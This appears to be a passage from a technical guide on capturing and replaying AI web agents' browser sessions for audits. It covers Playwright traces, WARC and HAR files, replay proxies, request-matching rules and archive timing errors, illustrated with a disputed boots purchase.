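Playwright can record both kinds. Agents commonly use it because it also comes as a server that offers browser functions to a model as tools. Playwright's *Trace viewer* describes the recording, called a trace, which can store DOM snapshots from before each action, at the moment of input and afterwards. The viewer highlights the element and the exact position of the click. The trace also contains a series of screenshots, console messages, and the headers and bodies of network requests and responses. For the click on "Add to basket", a reviewer could see the button, the basket afterwards and the shop's reply.

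Someone has to turn recording on. According to Playwright's *Tracing*, the agent starts and stops a trace with tools from an optional set. Another setting automatically saves a log of every session. The agent can also record a video that labels its actions, according to Playwright's *Video Recording*.

The usual trace settings for software tests don't suit audits. Playwright advises against tracing every test because it slows the run, and suggests recording only when a failed test is retried. Another option records every test but deletes the traces of those that pass. Under either setting, there would have been no trace of the boots purchase to check when the user complained a week later, because the agent completed it without an error.

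The snapshots in a trace can also be wrong. Playwright's developers call them "useful, but not perfect" and added an option to show the screenshot instead, which the reviewer can't scroll or inspect. Some errors can come from how the viewer rebuilds the page. A snapshot contains the elements, but the viewer takes images and stylesheets from the recorded traffic. If several responses have the same address, it uses the latest one from before the snapshot. A code comment in Playwright's *fix(trace viewer): prefer latest resource with the same url* calls this "most likely" the response that the page used. This doesn't affect the price of the boots if it was text in the DOM, but the product photo beside it is only probably the one the page showed.

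WebdriverIO, another automation tool, has a similar player that shows a reconstructed page for each action and lets the reviewer switch to a video if the trace includes one. This is useful in an audit because a reviewer who doubts the reconstruction can compare it with the video.

Cloud browser services, which run the browser on their own machines, often advertise "session recording" or "session replay". Either term can mean a video or a stream of DOM changes, so an operator should check which one a service provides and whether it also keeps the response bodies.

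### Connecting the log to the capture

A log and a capture are much less useful if nobody can tell which stored response belongs to which step. In the log pattern from the first section, each step had an observation, the agent's reasoning, an action and an address. To connect it to a capture, an operator can add three things:

*s*ᵢ = (*o*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ, *i*, *t*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ),

where *i* is the step number, *t* the time of the observation and *C* the set of capture records behind the page. For the boots results, the set includes at least the shop's HTML, the script that fills in the products, and the product list.

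Matching timestamps is the easiest way to link the agent's log to the archived responses, but also the most error-prone. Suppose the log records an observation at 10:14:22.973, shortly after the product list arrived. If the agent's program runs on a different machine from the browser and its clock is 0.8 seconds fast, the observation actually happened at 10:14:22.173. The browser had not yet requested the list, so the agent must have read the old one. Having a single program write all the timestamps avoids this problem. Otherwise, the operator can find an event that both machines recorded, such as a page navigation, and correct for the difference between its two timestamps.

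The program that controls the browser can avoid relying on clocks by counting the agent's actions and labeling each request with the current step number. HAR allows this through custom fields, whose names begin with an underscore, although other programs will ignore them. The number shows only the step in which a request began. A slow response from step 3 may arrive during step 4, and pages also send requests for advertising and statistics that are unrelated to the agent's clicks.

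Record identifiers are the most precise link, but they are awkward to look up. IIPC points out that archives typically have no index of record identifiers or digests, only of addresses and times. A log should therefore contain the address and date of each record as well as its identifier. The entry for the boots results could then include:

| Added to the log entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Step | 4 |
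| Time of observation | 27 November 2026, 10:14:22.973 UTC |
| Product list | Response record ending in f512, with its address and the time 10:14:22.417 |
| HTML and scripts | Their response records, in the same form |
| Page listing sent to the model | Resource record ending in 90ad |
| Screenshot | Resource record ending in 33e8 |

Some of these records may be missing because the browser already had the file. If the shop's script was in the cache from an earlier session, the browser may not have requested it again, and a tool that records only network traffic would have nothing to store. Adobe instructs Safari users to turn the cache off before they record. Starting every agent session with an empty cache has the same effect.

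The page listing needs a separate record because the accessibility tree that agents receive through Playwright differs from a server response or a DOM snapshot. ISO allows resource records with made-up addresses, so the listing and the screenshot can go into the same WARC file as the traffic. A checker can then compare the page listing with the product list in the traffic. If a cheaper pair of boots is in the product list but not in the page listing, the shop offered it but the model did not receive it at that step. If it is in both, the model received it and still chose the €79 boots.

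## How does a record-and-replay proxy bring the old page back?

A WARC or HAR file may contain everything the boot shop sent, but a browser that opens the shop's address will still contact the live shop. A replay proxy sits between the browser and the network and answers from the file instead. Operators often use the same program to record the agent's session and later replay it.

### Recording the traffic

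Nearly all websites encrypt their traffic with HTTPS, so an ordinary proxy passes on bytes that it can't read. The Internet Archive's *Warcprox*, the manual for a proxy that writes WARC files, describes how a recording proxy gets around this:

1. The agent's browser asks the proxy for a tunnel to the shop.
2. The proxy creates a certificate in the shop's name and presents it to the browser. Websites use certificates to prove their identity and set up encryption.
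3. The browser and the proxy set up an encrypted connection.
4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real shop.
5. It decrypts whatever arrives from either side, stores a copy, encrypts it again and sends it on.

Attackers use the same technique to read other people's traffic, so browsers reject the proxy's certificate unless the operator marks its issuer as trusted. Once the issuer is trusted, anyone who holds the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to that browser. Chromium's *Web Page Replay*, the guide to a tool for testing Chrome's speed, warns that installing its test issuer compromises the machine. It suggests trying a Chrome setting that accepts only certificates with particular keys first. An agent should probably replay pages in a separate browser profile or virtual machine.

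The agent needs little change to work with a proxy. *WAREX* (2025), which tests how web agents cope with unreliable sites, sent all of a Playwright browser's traffic through a proxy by adding one setting. It also tried redirecting all of the machine's traffic, which covers programs that ignore proxy settings.

Some recording settings leave gaps in the capture. According to *Options*, the settings list for the widely used open-source proxy mitmproxy, an operator can let large responses pass straight through to the browser, but the proxy doesn't store their bodies unless the operator changes a second setting. Another option, off by default, removes the request headers that allow a server to answer "not modified" instead of sending the file again.

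### Answering from the capture

To replay the session, the operator starts a browser with a fresh profile, ideally the same version the agent used, and cuts it off from the internet. Chromium's tool does this by starting Chrome with a rule that maps every website's name to the operator's own machine. A request for the boot shop then reaches the proxy, which presents a certificate in the shop's name, searches the capture and returns the stored response. The browser runs the shop's scripts again, and the proxy answers their requests from the capture too.

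The capture may hold several responses to the same request. For example, if the agent opened its basket before and after adding the boots, the capture holds one response with an empty basket and another with the boots in it, both for the same address.

Replay programs differ in how they choose among several recorded responses to the same request. *Configuring the Web Archive* explains that pywb lets the operator set a date and time for the replay. Without one, pywb uses the latest capture, so the boots would be in the basket before the agent had added them. The code documentation for Chromium's tool on pkg.go.dev (2024) describes an option to serve such responses in the order in which the tool recorded them. By default, mitmproxy uses each stored response once and then removes it, so if the browser opens the basket a third time during replay, no response is left.

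### Rewriting links, and service workers

Public web archives can hardly ask every visitor to install a certificate, so many of them rewrite links instead. As pywb's *Rewriter* explains, the archive puts its own address in front of the original one:

```
https://shop.example/boots
http://localhost:8080/my-coll/20261127101422mp_/https://shop.example/boots
```

pywb makes this change in HTML, stylesheets and HTTP headers. It leaves addresses inside scripts alone, but wraps the scripts in code that imitates the original environment. If a script reads the page's location, for example, the code can supply the shop's address instead of the archive's.

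Rewriting can miss an address that a script assembles from parts. The documentation of swayback, an experimental replay tool, gives the example of Instagram profile pages, which load more posts as the visitor scrolls. The responses are JSON data containing image addresses, which the archive has to find and rewrite. A site could also send only an image number for a script to insert into a template, leaving no complete address to find. According to notes from Servo, a browser engine whose developers test it on archived pages, the browser fetches any missed address from the live internet. For the boots, this could put today's price of €95 on a page from 27 November.

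A service worker, a script that the browser installs for a website, can intercept such requests however the page's scripts assembled the addresses. Webrecorder's *wabac.js* uses one to replay archives inside an ordinary browser, and is the core of the viewer ReplayWeb.page. wabac.js still has to rewrite links, because the replayed pages are not at their original addresses. In swayback, a service worker could not intercept full links to other domains. pywb has offered optional replay inside the browser since version 2.9.

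| Method | Address in the browser | What the operator sets up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link rewriting | The archive's | A web server | Addresses that scripts assemble can escape |
| Service worker | The archive's | A viewer page | Still needs rewriting; links to other domains can escape |
| Proxy | The original | Proxy settings and a trusted certificate | Takes more work and weakens the browser's security |

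A proxy is usually the best choice for re-running an agent's actions, because the logged addresses stay valid, and so do selectors that contain a link's address. If the agent chooses its actions again instead of repeating the logged ones, it still sees the shop's address in its observations. ReplayWeb.page is much easier for someone who only wants to look at the boots page.

Even as a proxy, pywb by default adds a banner to each page marking it as a replay. The banner could cover or shift a button that the log records by its coordinates, so an operator should turn the banner off before re-running clicks.

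### Fixing the clock and random numbers

The same scripts and responses can still produce a different page, because scripts also read values that no response contains. Slides by Goel (2023) list the time, random numbers, performance measurements, the browser, the operating system, the screen size and the visitor's location, among others. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2025) describes how Old Dominion University's web archiving group encountered this problem with advertisements. Scripts put random values into the ads' addresses and generated new values during replay, so the requests failed.

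A replay program can replace the browser's clock and random number functions with predictable ones. Chromium's tool inserts a script at the top of each page for this. In an older version of that script from Chromium, the *n*th random number and the *n*th reading of the clock are:

*R*(*n*) = 0.462 + 0.1 · ⌊(*n* − 1)/25⌋, keeping only the part after the decimal point,

*T*(*n*) = *T*₀ + 50 ms · ⌊(*n* − 1)/25⌋,

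where *T*₀ is usually the time of the recording and the brackets mean rounding down. The first 25 random numbers are therefore all 0.462, and the next 25 are all 0.562. This is presumably deliberate. If a page requests one extra random number during replay, most of the later ones stay the same, whereas an ordinary random sequence would shift by one place and change nearly all of them.

The clock now advances only when a script reads it. Suppose the shop's page checks the time once a second and removes a sale banner after five seconds. The clock takes about 2,500 readings to advance five seconds, so the banner would stay for more than 40 minutes. Goel warns that removing all such variation can break a page, because some of the page's functions depend on it.

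Using this script while recording as well, so that both runs start with the same values, creates a further risk. The script also replaces the browser's secure random number generator, which websites may use to create secret tokens, so those tokens would be predictable during a real purchase.

*Web Replay* (Burg, 2014) proposed a different method for WebKit, the engine behind Safari. The browser stores the starting value of its random number generator and every reading of the clock, then reuses them during replay. The live page gets real time and real random numbers while the agent is using it, which is better for an audit. But this method needs a modified browser, and the scripts have to read the clock in the same order during recording and replay.

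In proxy mode, pywb can override dates and random numbers, but this is off by default. For mitmproxy, somebody has to add a script to override them, as davehunt noted in Mozilla's bug tracker.

An inserted script changes only the time that the page's scripts read. The browser still uses the computer's clock to decide whether a cookie has expired, and the basket cookie may have expired within the week. According to mitmproxy's *Features*, the proxy by default moves cookie expiry times and the dates in response headers forward by the time that has passed since the recording. The cookie then works again, but a checker who wants to know when the shop sent a response must look up the date in the capture.

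### Matching a request to a stored response

Fixing the clock does not make every request identical, so the proxy needs a rule for deciding which stored response answers which request. Suppose the capture contains two searches, because the agent first chose size 41 by mistake:

```
A: GET /search?q=boots&size=41&ts=1000&sid=a8    cheapest pair €69
B: GET /search?q=boots&size=42&ts=1001&sid=a8    cheapest pair €79
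```

The shop's script adds a timestamp, ts, and a session number, sid. Both are volatile parameters, which differ on every visit. During replay, the script requests:

```
GET /search?q=boots&size=42&ts=2044&sid=f3
```

The strictest rule accepts only an exact match. Playwright replays HAR files this way, comparing the address, the method (such as GET or POST) and, for POST requests, the body. If several stored requests match, it picks the one with the most matching headers. Neither A nor B matches the new search exactly, so this rule finds nothing.

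The proxy can instead ignore a set *V* of volatile parameters. It reduces every request *r* to a key,

key(*r*) = (method, path, all parameters of *r* that are not in *V*),

and two requests match if their keys are equal.

| Parameters in *V* | Key of the new request | Stored matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | /search?q=boots&size=42&ts=2044&sid=f3 | None | Missing response |
| ts, sid | /search?q=boots&size=42 | B | Correct list, from €79 |
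| ts, sid, size | /search?q=boots | A and B | Possibly the list for size 41, from €69 |

If the rule also ignores size, a proxy that takes the first match returns A. The page loads without an error, and the filter may still display 42, because the browser set it before sending the request. A checker would see a €69 pair and conclude that the agent had overlooked it. A missing response is easier to notice, because the product list doesn't load and the proxy can log the failed request.

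An operator can test a rule before the replay by computing the key of every stored request and checking whether any requests with the same key have different responses. Here A and B would share a key, which shows that the rule should not ignore size. The test also flags harmless cases, such as the basket whose contents changed. It misses a problem if the capture contains only one of the conflicting requests. If the agent had searched only for size 41, the test would find no conflict, but a replayed search for size 42 would still get the list for 41.

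### Which rules fail visibly?

A rule can list the parameters to ignore, as in mitmproxy, or the parameters that must agree. pywb's *Fuzzy Match Rules* (2014) has an example of the second kind, in which a request with the same "id" parameter matches even if all its other parameters are different.

These two kinds of rule fail differently when a site adds a parameter that the rule's author did not expect. If the shop starts letting visitors filter by colour, a rule that requires only q and size to match may return black boots for a brown search, while a rule that ignores only ts and sid keeps the colours apart. If the shop instead adds another volatile parameter, the ignore list causes a missing response. The ignore list is safer for an audit because somebody can investigate a missing response.

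Rules also go out of date. *fuzzy matching* (2020), a blog post that discusses Facebook, points out that a rule breaks if the site renames the parameter it matches. This can't happen within one finished capture, but an operator who reuses rules for a new recording should test them again.

Requests with bodies are harder to match. *Server replay with POST*, a question on mitmproxy's forum, describes a recording of several POST requests to one address with different bodies. Nothing matched when the proxy compared the bodies, and every request got the first stored response when it ignored them. mitmproxy now has an option to ignore named fields in ordinary form data, but replaying a shop that sends its searches as JSON would need a custom script. Chromium's tool does not compare bodies at all, according to pkg.go.dev.

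Many programs loosen their matching rules further when they find no match. According to its source code, pywb tries an exact lookup first, then a rule for the site, then a general comparison. For some file types, and for requests other than GET, the general comparison can accept any stored address with the same path, even if the parameters differ. This is sensible for a stylesheet whose version number has changed, but risky for a product search. pywb labels these results as fuzzy matches, and the operator can turn them off.

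Chromium's tool can look for a similar address and gives each candidate a match ratio. In the boots example, the replayed search for size 42 differs from B in five characters, all in ts and sid. If the clock and random numbers are fixed, a search for size 43, which the agent never made, might differ from B in only one. A measure that counts differing characters would therefore rank the wrong match above the right one. The pkg.go.dev documentation lists a setting that turns off matching by similarity.

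Even the right response may not work unchanged, because it can contain a volatile value. pywb's manual describes responses that call a function whose name came from the request. If the stored response calls "jQuery456" but the page now expects "jQuery123", pywb replaces the old name with the new one. The page needs this change to work, but the replayed response is then no longer byte for byte what the server sent.

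### Generating the rules automatically

Writing matching rules by hand for thousands of sites would take a very long time. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) describe how they automated this work at Apple. They wanted to train agents on real websites, but timeouts and bot detection made training on the live web unstable.

In this system, an agent first browses a site while Playwright records all HTTP traffic with every parameter intact. The system then plays the session back and collects the requests that have no match. It compares each one loosely with the recorded requests to find which parameters have changed. In the boots example, it would ideally pair the new search with B and report ts and sid as the changed parameters.

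The system uses these reports to generate rules for the site that remove volatile parameters from addresses, headers and POST bodies. If a request still has no match, the system tries several levels of looser matching. It also returns made-up replies to requests that the page doesn't need, such as those to analytics services. Finally, it tests the rules by playing the session back with no network connection. Kar and colleagues kept only sessions in which the agent completed its task from the stored responses.

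Loose comparison is less risky here than during an audit because it only suggests a rule, which the system can then test. It could still suggest a bad rule if, for example, the playback happened to select size 43 instead of 42, because size would then look like another parameter that changes between visits.

Kar and colleagues drew tasks from a collection covering 146,000 websites and ended up with 15,600 stored environments and tasks. They also had a coding agent build artificial websites for training, and compared these with the stored environments using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

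| Training of the 8B model | Online-Mind2Web (varied live sites) | DeepShop (shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 24.1% |
| Stored real sites | 35.3% | 35.8% |
| Artificial sites | 39.2% | 34.2% |

The stored pages were evidently realistic enough to teach skills that worked on live sites. But these results don't show how often a request received the wrong response, and Kar and colleagues don't report it. The final check would catch a wrong response that stopped the agent from finishing, but it might miss a product list for the wrong size. An occasional wrong list probably does little harm in training, but it could decide the outcome of the boots dispute.

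Kar and colleagues describe their stored environments as "a narrow and partial view of live websites". The environments are static, so they don't show how a site changes over time or reproduce the full complexity of dynamic web applications. The method also works only for sites that allow stable recordings. Tasks that require the site to remember changes are difficult to extract from stored traffic, which was one reason for building the artificial sites. Kar and colleagues could also discard sessions that did not replay properly, which an auditor can't do.

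### What to do when nothing matches

Some requests will have no stored response, whatever the rules. By default, mitmproxy forwards such a request to the live site. It can instead drop the request or return an empty response with status code 204, 400, 404 or 500.

This default is dangerous in an audit. If the timestamp in the boots search has changed and the proxy has no rule to ignore it, the proxy fetches today's list, and €95 appears on the old page without an error. The same can happen if the browser requests a list twice but requested it only once during the recording, because mitmproxy has already used up its copy. If the payment request contains a new token, the proxy could send the payment to the shop again.

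| Policy | What the checker sees | Acceptable in an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Part of the page is missing | Yes, if the proxy logs every missing response |
| Invented reply | Usually nothing unusual | Only for listed addresses that don't affect the page, such as analytics |
| Nearest stored reply | A plausible page that may be wrong | Only for exploring, with a clear label; not as evidence of what the agent saw |
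| Fetch from the live site | Old and new content mixed together | No |

An error alone may not alert the checker that a response is missing. If the product request fails, the shop's script might display "No products found", which looks like a real answer. A 204 response makes this more likely because that code means success without content. Dropping the connection signals the failure more clearly, but the checker should still read the log of missing responses alongside the screenshots.

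Errors are a bigger problem for benchmarks than for audits. *TimeWarp* considered testing agents on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old pages, but decided against it partly because an agent gets an error when it goes to a page or state outside the archive. A benchmark designer may reasonably want agents to explore. In an audit, an error is the correct result because the capture contains no evidence of what the shop would have returned.

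The surest way to prevent live fetches is to run the browser and the proxy without an internet connection, as Kar and colleagues did when they tested their rules. With mitmproxy, this requires a setting that delays connections to the real server, because otherwise the proxy may try to connect even when it has a stored response.

The proxy should also log how it found each response. For the disputed search, the entry might read "record B; ignored ts and sid; no looser matching", so a checker could compare the two requests.

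## How closely does a replayed page match what the agent saw?

Even if the proxy finds the right response to every request, the browser still has to run the page's scripts again, and they may behave differently the second time. Security researchers have the same problem when they use old captures to study how websites worked. Hantke and colleagues measured the difference with WebREC, a recorder they built into Chromium.

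### One visit, recorded several ways

Websites can change between visits, so Hantke and colleagues made all their recordings of a site during a single visit. They loaded each site on a list of the 10,000 most popular. The browser's traffic passed through two proxies, one from the mitmproxy project, which produced a HAR file, and Warcprox, which produced a WARC file. WebREC recorded from inside the browser in its own format, .web. A small script added to each page counted how often the page's scripts called certain browser functions, and these counts served as the baseline.

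Hantke and colleagues then replayed the HAR files with mitmproxy and the WARC files with pywb, using the same browser and counting script. They did not replay the .web files, because these already list the calls.

The functions they counted either read and change a page's styles or pass messages between parts of a page, such as embedded frames. The 8,150 sites where the recording and both replays worked produced 42,179 counts, one for each function that a site used. If the boot shop's page called a style function 30 times, those 30 calls make one count, and a replay matches it only if it also calls that function exactly 30 times.

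| Compared with the original visit | .web | HAR replay | WARC replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of calls | 39,098 (92.7%) | 22,688 (53.8%) | 22,645 (53.7%) |
| More calls | 2,918 (6.9%) | 1,934 (4.6%) | 1,725 (4.1%) |
| Fewer calls | 163 (0.4%) | 17,557 (41.6%) | 17,809 (42.2%) |
| Average difference across sites | 0.7% | 13.9% | 13.3% |

The percentages in the first three rows are each count divided by 42,179. Two figures in the paper's table don't fit its totals. One is the 37% for HAR counts with fewer calls. The other is the 39,603 for .web counts that matched, where the paper's text gives 39,098, which does fit.

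WARC and HAR performed about equally well, so the choice between them seems to matter little for this purpose. The 93% for .web measures how closely WebREC's record matched the counting script's record of the same visit, whereas the 54% measures how often a page did the same thing when it ran again.

Hantke and colleagues did not make a second live visit, so some of the 13% or 14% difference might also appear between two live visits a minute apart. But they also left out 329 recorded sites because at least one replay failed completely, for instance by timing out. Counting those as mismatches would make replay look slightly worse.

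Another of their experiments, more relevant to agents, looked for event handlers, which are pieces of code that run when something happens on the page, such as a click. It covered only handlers that scripts had written into the page as text. The checking program found them on 1,644 sites during the original visits, but on only 1,472 in the WARC replays (10% fewer) and 1,368 in the HAR replays (17% fewer). If the handler for an "Add to basket" button is missing, the button may look normal but do nothing when clicked.

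The checking program had been a larger source of error. Hantke and colleagues took it from an earlier study, and at first it reported such handlers on 6,188 sites. Most of these were false alarms caused by bugs, which Hantke's team fixed with the original researchers. An operator who builds a program to compare replays should therefore test it on pages where the correct result is known.

### Why a page behaves differently the second time

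Advertising explains some of the missing calls. In one example, a live page fetched a Google advertisement a few seconds after loading, which set off many style calls. The replayed page showed only a static logo. Sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls during replay, probably because the bot check needs to exchange messages with a live server.

Timing can instead raise the count. Stored responses arrive almost at once, so calls that a page repeats at intervals may start earlier and occur more often before the measurement ends. Hantke and colleagues offer these explanations but don't estimate how much of the difference each accounts for. Fixed clocks and better matching rules might remove part of the difference.

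Browsers also change their rules. Until 2015, Chromium would run a script that arrived without encryption on an otherwise encrypted page, but later versions block it. A current browser replaying such a page from 2010 will block scripts that ran for visitors at the time. Hantke and colleagues used the same browser for recording and replay, so their figures do not include this effect, and its size is unclear.

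The browser version will rarely matter when replaying a purchase made last week, but it may cause real problems in five years. The simplest precaution is to store a copy of the browser with the capture. The operating system and language settings can also affect how the page appears. For example, a script that formats prices for the visitor's language might display "79 €" where the agent saw "€79". Some differences also arise between browsers that run with a visible window and those that run without one, as agents' browsers often do.

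### Storing what the page did

The .web format avoids these problems by storing the page's behaviour, so nobody has to reproduce it. Each archive contains a screenshot from the end of the recording, a HAR file, and a graph of what happened in the browser. The graph links each actor, such as a script, to the things it acted on, such as page elements, network requests and browser functions.

In the boots case, the graph should show that a particular script requested the product list and then added the element for the €79 pair. A checker can look this up without running the script, so the answer can't change with the clock, the ads or the browser version.

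The extra information takes up little space. The average .web archive was 10.2 megabytes, and the HAR file made up 8.2 of those. Recording it is harder because the agent has to use a modified browser. According to Hantke and colleagues' instructions for their software, the current version runs in the test edition of the Brave browser. The graph also leaves out service workers, so it may miss part of what happened on a site that relies on them.

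A graph of past behaviour can't show what would have happened if the agent had clicked something else. To let the agent choose again, an operator has to replay the HAR file inside the .web archive, and the replayed page can then differ from what the agent saw for all the usual reasons.

### Do the missing calls matter?

Counts of script calls do not measure how different a page looks or whether an agent would have decided differently. A missing advertisement could remove hundreds of style calls while every price stays the same. Conversely, if the proxy returned the list for size 41 instead of size 42, and both lists had ten products, the page might make the same number of calls but show the wrong boots. The 54% is a share of counts, about five per site on average, rather than a share of pages, so it does not mean that 46% of replayed pages were wrong.

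*Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages* (Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha, 2026) examines more directly whether an archived copy works like the original. It studies archives that rewrite links and scripts, and shows that these edits can break a page even when the archive has all of its files. One example in Zhu and colleagues' slides had lost its carousel, a rotating display of images. In the most widely used archiving system, 15% of pages no longer behaved like the original. Fixing the bugs their tool identified reduced this to 9%.

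These figures are probably a better guide than the script-call counts to how often a public archive's copy is faulty. They may overstate the fault rate for a replay proxy, which needs fewer edits. They don't measure how often the fault affected something a visitor would base a decision on. No study described here has measured that for agent sessions, so an operator has to test it on its own recordings.

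### When an archive combines different dates

If the capture of the boots session lacks the product list because the list exceeded the recording program's size limit, a public web archive might have a copy from around the same date. Using that copy risks a temporal violation, a replayed page whose parts come from different dates and never appeared together on the live site.

A replayed page can mix parts saved on different dates because archives such as the Wayback Machine fill in each part with the copy closest in date to the page, even if that copy is later. If the archive had product lists from 20 November and 3 December, a page from 27 November would display the December list, which may already contain a new price of €95.

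Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, found this happening on a large scale with CNN's homepage. In April 2015, CNN began sending HTML that lacked most of the page's stories, which scripts then fetched in separate files. The Internet Archive's usual crawler, Heritrix, downloads pages without running their scripts, so it did not request these files. For more than a year, the archive had many copies of CNN's homepage but very few of the stories that belonged on it.

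Weigle and colleagues compared the date of each archived homepage with the date of the nearest file for the section below the lead story.

| Gap between page and stories | April 2015 to July 2016 (17,805 copies) | July 2016 to September 2022 (154,917 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hour | 99% | 61% |
| More than 6 hours | 96% | 9% |
| More than 24 hours | 89% | 1% |
| More than 48 hours | 84% | 0.3% |

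The 84% in the last row represents 14,902 copies. The gap was longest, at about 90 days, on 8 October 2015, halfway between a file from 10 July and the next one from 6 January 2016. Homepages from just before that day displayed stories from July, and those from just after it displayed stories from January.

The lead story could be wrong as well. In a sample of 600 copies from September 2015 to July 2016, 45 had the same main headline, which was from the time of the Democratic Party's convention in July 2016. Some of those 45 copies were dated months before the convention.

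A reader would have had little chance of noticing, because CNN's homepage did not display a date and the stories looked normal. The Wayback Machine has a panel that lists the dates of a page's parts, but Weigle and colleagues found that it left out JSON files, which CNN later used for its stories.

The archive's copies improved greatly after July 2016, but parts of a shop's page captured an hour apart can still fail to match. If a pair of boots went on sale at noon, a page from 11:40 combined with a product list from 12:30 would show a price that an agent visiting at 11:40 could not have seen.

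A file can still be correct despite a large time gap. A logo from nine years earlier is fine if the site has used the same one ever since. If an archive has copies of a file from before and after the session with the same digest, the file probably did not change in between. This check works well for logos, stylesheets and many scripts, but less well for a product list, since a price can change and then change back.

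### Why the agent's own capture is safer

When a browser loads a page, it also requests the files that the page's scripts need, usually within seconds. Weigle and colleagues therefore recommend using a real browser to archive pages that depend on such files, although this is too slow for crawling whole sites. An agent already uses a browser and visits only a few pages, so speed is less of a problem. If the operator stores everything the browser receives, the boots page and its product list will come from the same visit.

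The advantage disappears if the replay program fetches missing parts from elsewhere. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (Garg, Jayanetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Wayback Machine tries to complete old pages by requesting missing files from the live web. This is reasonable for a library that wants to save a missing picture while it still exists, but in an audit the operator should turn off such functions, including any that fetch from public archives, for the same reason that a replay proxy's live fetches should be turned off.

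Garg and colleagues also show why a log of missing responses can be hard to read. Some archived pages repeatedly request a file the archive doesn't have, and one averaged more than 1,000 requests a minute. Radio playlists, sports scores and rotating banners often cause this. A checker should count distinct missing requests separately from repeats, because a broken banner's repeated requests could hide the one failed request for the product list.

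A stored page may look different when it is replayed later, even if its files stay the same. Weigle and colleagues mention that archived pages can change after an upgrade to the replay software or when an archive moves. WS-DL's *The Disintegration Loops* (2026) describes a page in Perma.cc, an archive for preserving cited pages. The archived copy now looks different, although the group believes that the stored files are unchanged. The operator should therefore keep both the browser and the version of the replay software that passed its tests.

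### Can a public archive fill the gap?

The archive will often have no suitable copy. WS-DL's *The Wayback Machine is now much larger* (2025) reports that 45% of the Arabic and English news stories it studied, published by four major outlets between 1999 and 2022, were not in any archive. For stories published since 2013, the figure was 21%. The Wayback Machine is larger than all other web archives combined, so the others can rarely fill its gaps. Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues, in *You Call This Archaeology?*, likewise found the Internet Archive to be the best source for security studies, though with pitfalls.

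Coverage of news sites has become less reliable since then. Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, counted 1.2 million Wayback Machine copies of 100 major news homepages from 1 January to 15 May 2025, but only 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October, according to Gizmodo. The average interval between copies of a homepage grew from about 16 minutes to more than two hours. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, confirmed that some archiving projects had broken down in May.

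Many publishers have also begun to block the archive because they fear AI companies will use it to get their articles for training. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported in April that 23 major news sites and Reddit were blocking its crawler. By June, 340 local outlets were restricting the archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that Graham considers the publishers' fear unfounded because the archive already limits bulk downloads.

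The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. So if a checker finds no copy there, that doesn't mean the page never existed, or even that the archive never saved it.

These reports concern news sites, and shops may behave differently. But a crawler would rarely capture a shop's list of size 42 walking boots, sorted by price, in the same hour as the agent saw it. Even if it did, the site might have sent the crawler a different version. CNN, for example, usually redirects archives outside the United States to its international homepage.

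A public archive can still supply a stylesheet or a logo, and an independent copy of the product page may support one side of a dispute. If the Wayback Machine shows the boots at €79 on both 26 and 28 November, the agent probably saw that price on the 27th. The checker should present these copies of the page as separate evidence with their own dates and keep them out of the replay, where they would look like part of the agent's session.

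### Comparing the replay with the log

The agent's log makes it possible to test a replay directly, because it contains what the agent observed at each step. A practical test could work as follows:

1. Set up the browser version, window size, language and time zone that the agent used.
2. Repeat the logged actions against the capture, and wait at each step until the page has received its data.
3. Take a screenshot and produce the page listing with the same program that produced the original.
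4. Compare both with the log, and note which stored responses the page used.

The window size can affect which files a page requests as well as how it looks. CNN's scripts requested different story files depending on the window's width, so a replay in a narrower window could request files that the capture does not contain.

Automatic screenshot comparison can flag trivial changes and miss important ones. In a 1280 by 720 pixel window, a 300 by 250 pixel advertisement takes up about 8% of the picture, while the text "€79" might fit into 40 by 20 pixels, or less than 0.1%. A program that ignores differences below 1% would flag a missing advertisement but miss a changed price. Zhu and colleagues report a false positive rate of around 70% for methods that compare screenshots or browser errors. Their own tool, which compares how scripts ran, reduced it to below 10%. A screenshot mismatch is therefore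 a reason for somebody to look at the page, but by itself it is weak evidence that the replay failed.

Text is easier to compare, but an overall similarity score has the same weakness. If one price differs in a listing of 500 words, the two texts are still 99.8% identical. A better check compares the facts that could have affected the agent's choice, such as product names, prices, sizes, availability and the order of the results. It should ignore reference numbers such as ref_14.

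An operator can then report the match rate

*M* = (steps whose relevant facts all match) / (all logged steps).

Suppose ten of the twelve steps in the boots session match, one shows a different price, and the replay never reaches the last. The match rate is 10/12, or 83%. Leaving out the unreached step would raise the rate to 91%, so the operator should count it. The report should also identify the first step that differed, because later differences may follow from it. A mismatch on the page where the agent chose the boots matters far more than one on the homepage.

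Repeating the whole replay a few times helps to find the cause of a mismatch. If the price is €79 in some replays and €69 in others, the likely cause is timing or the choice between stored responses. If every replay shows €69 but the log has €79, the proxy may be returning the wrong response each time.

One perfect session is weak evidence that the replay program is reliable in general. If 12 out of 12 steps match, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence limit, assuming the steps are independent. With 300 matching steps out of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. The operator would need to draw those steps from many sites, since one difficult site can cause the same failure repeatedly.

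The test can only check what the log contains, but the user in the boots case wants to know about products that the agent may never have scrolled to. If the visible products match the log, and the proxy's log shows that the whole list came from one exactly matched response, the checker has good reason to trust the rest of the list too. If the products further down came from a second request, the checker has to examine the response to that request separately, because the match at the top of the page isn't evidence about them. These checks would not reveal tampering if someone had altered the log and the capture to agree with each other.

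## What have agent benchmarks learned from frozen pages?

An auditor replaying one session and a benchmark designer testing many agents on the same pages both need pages that don't change. In most benchmarks the agent chooses its own actions instead of repeating logged ones, so benchmark designers also have experience with agents that request something nobody recorded.

### From cached traffic to single steps

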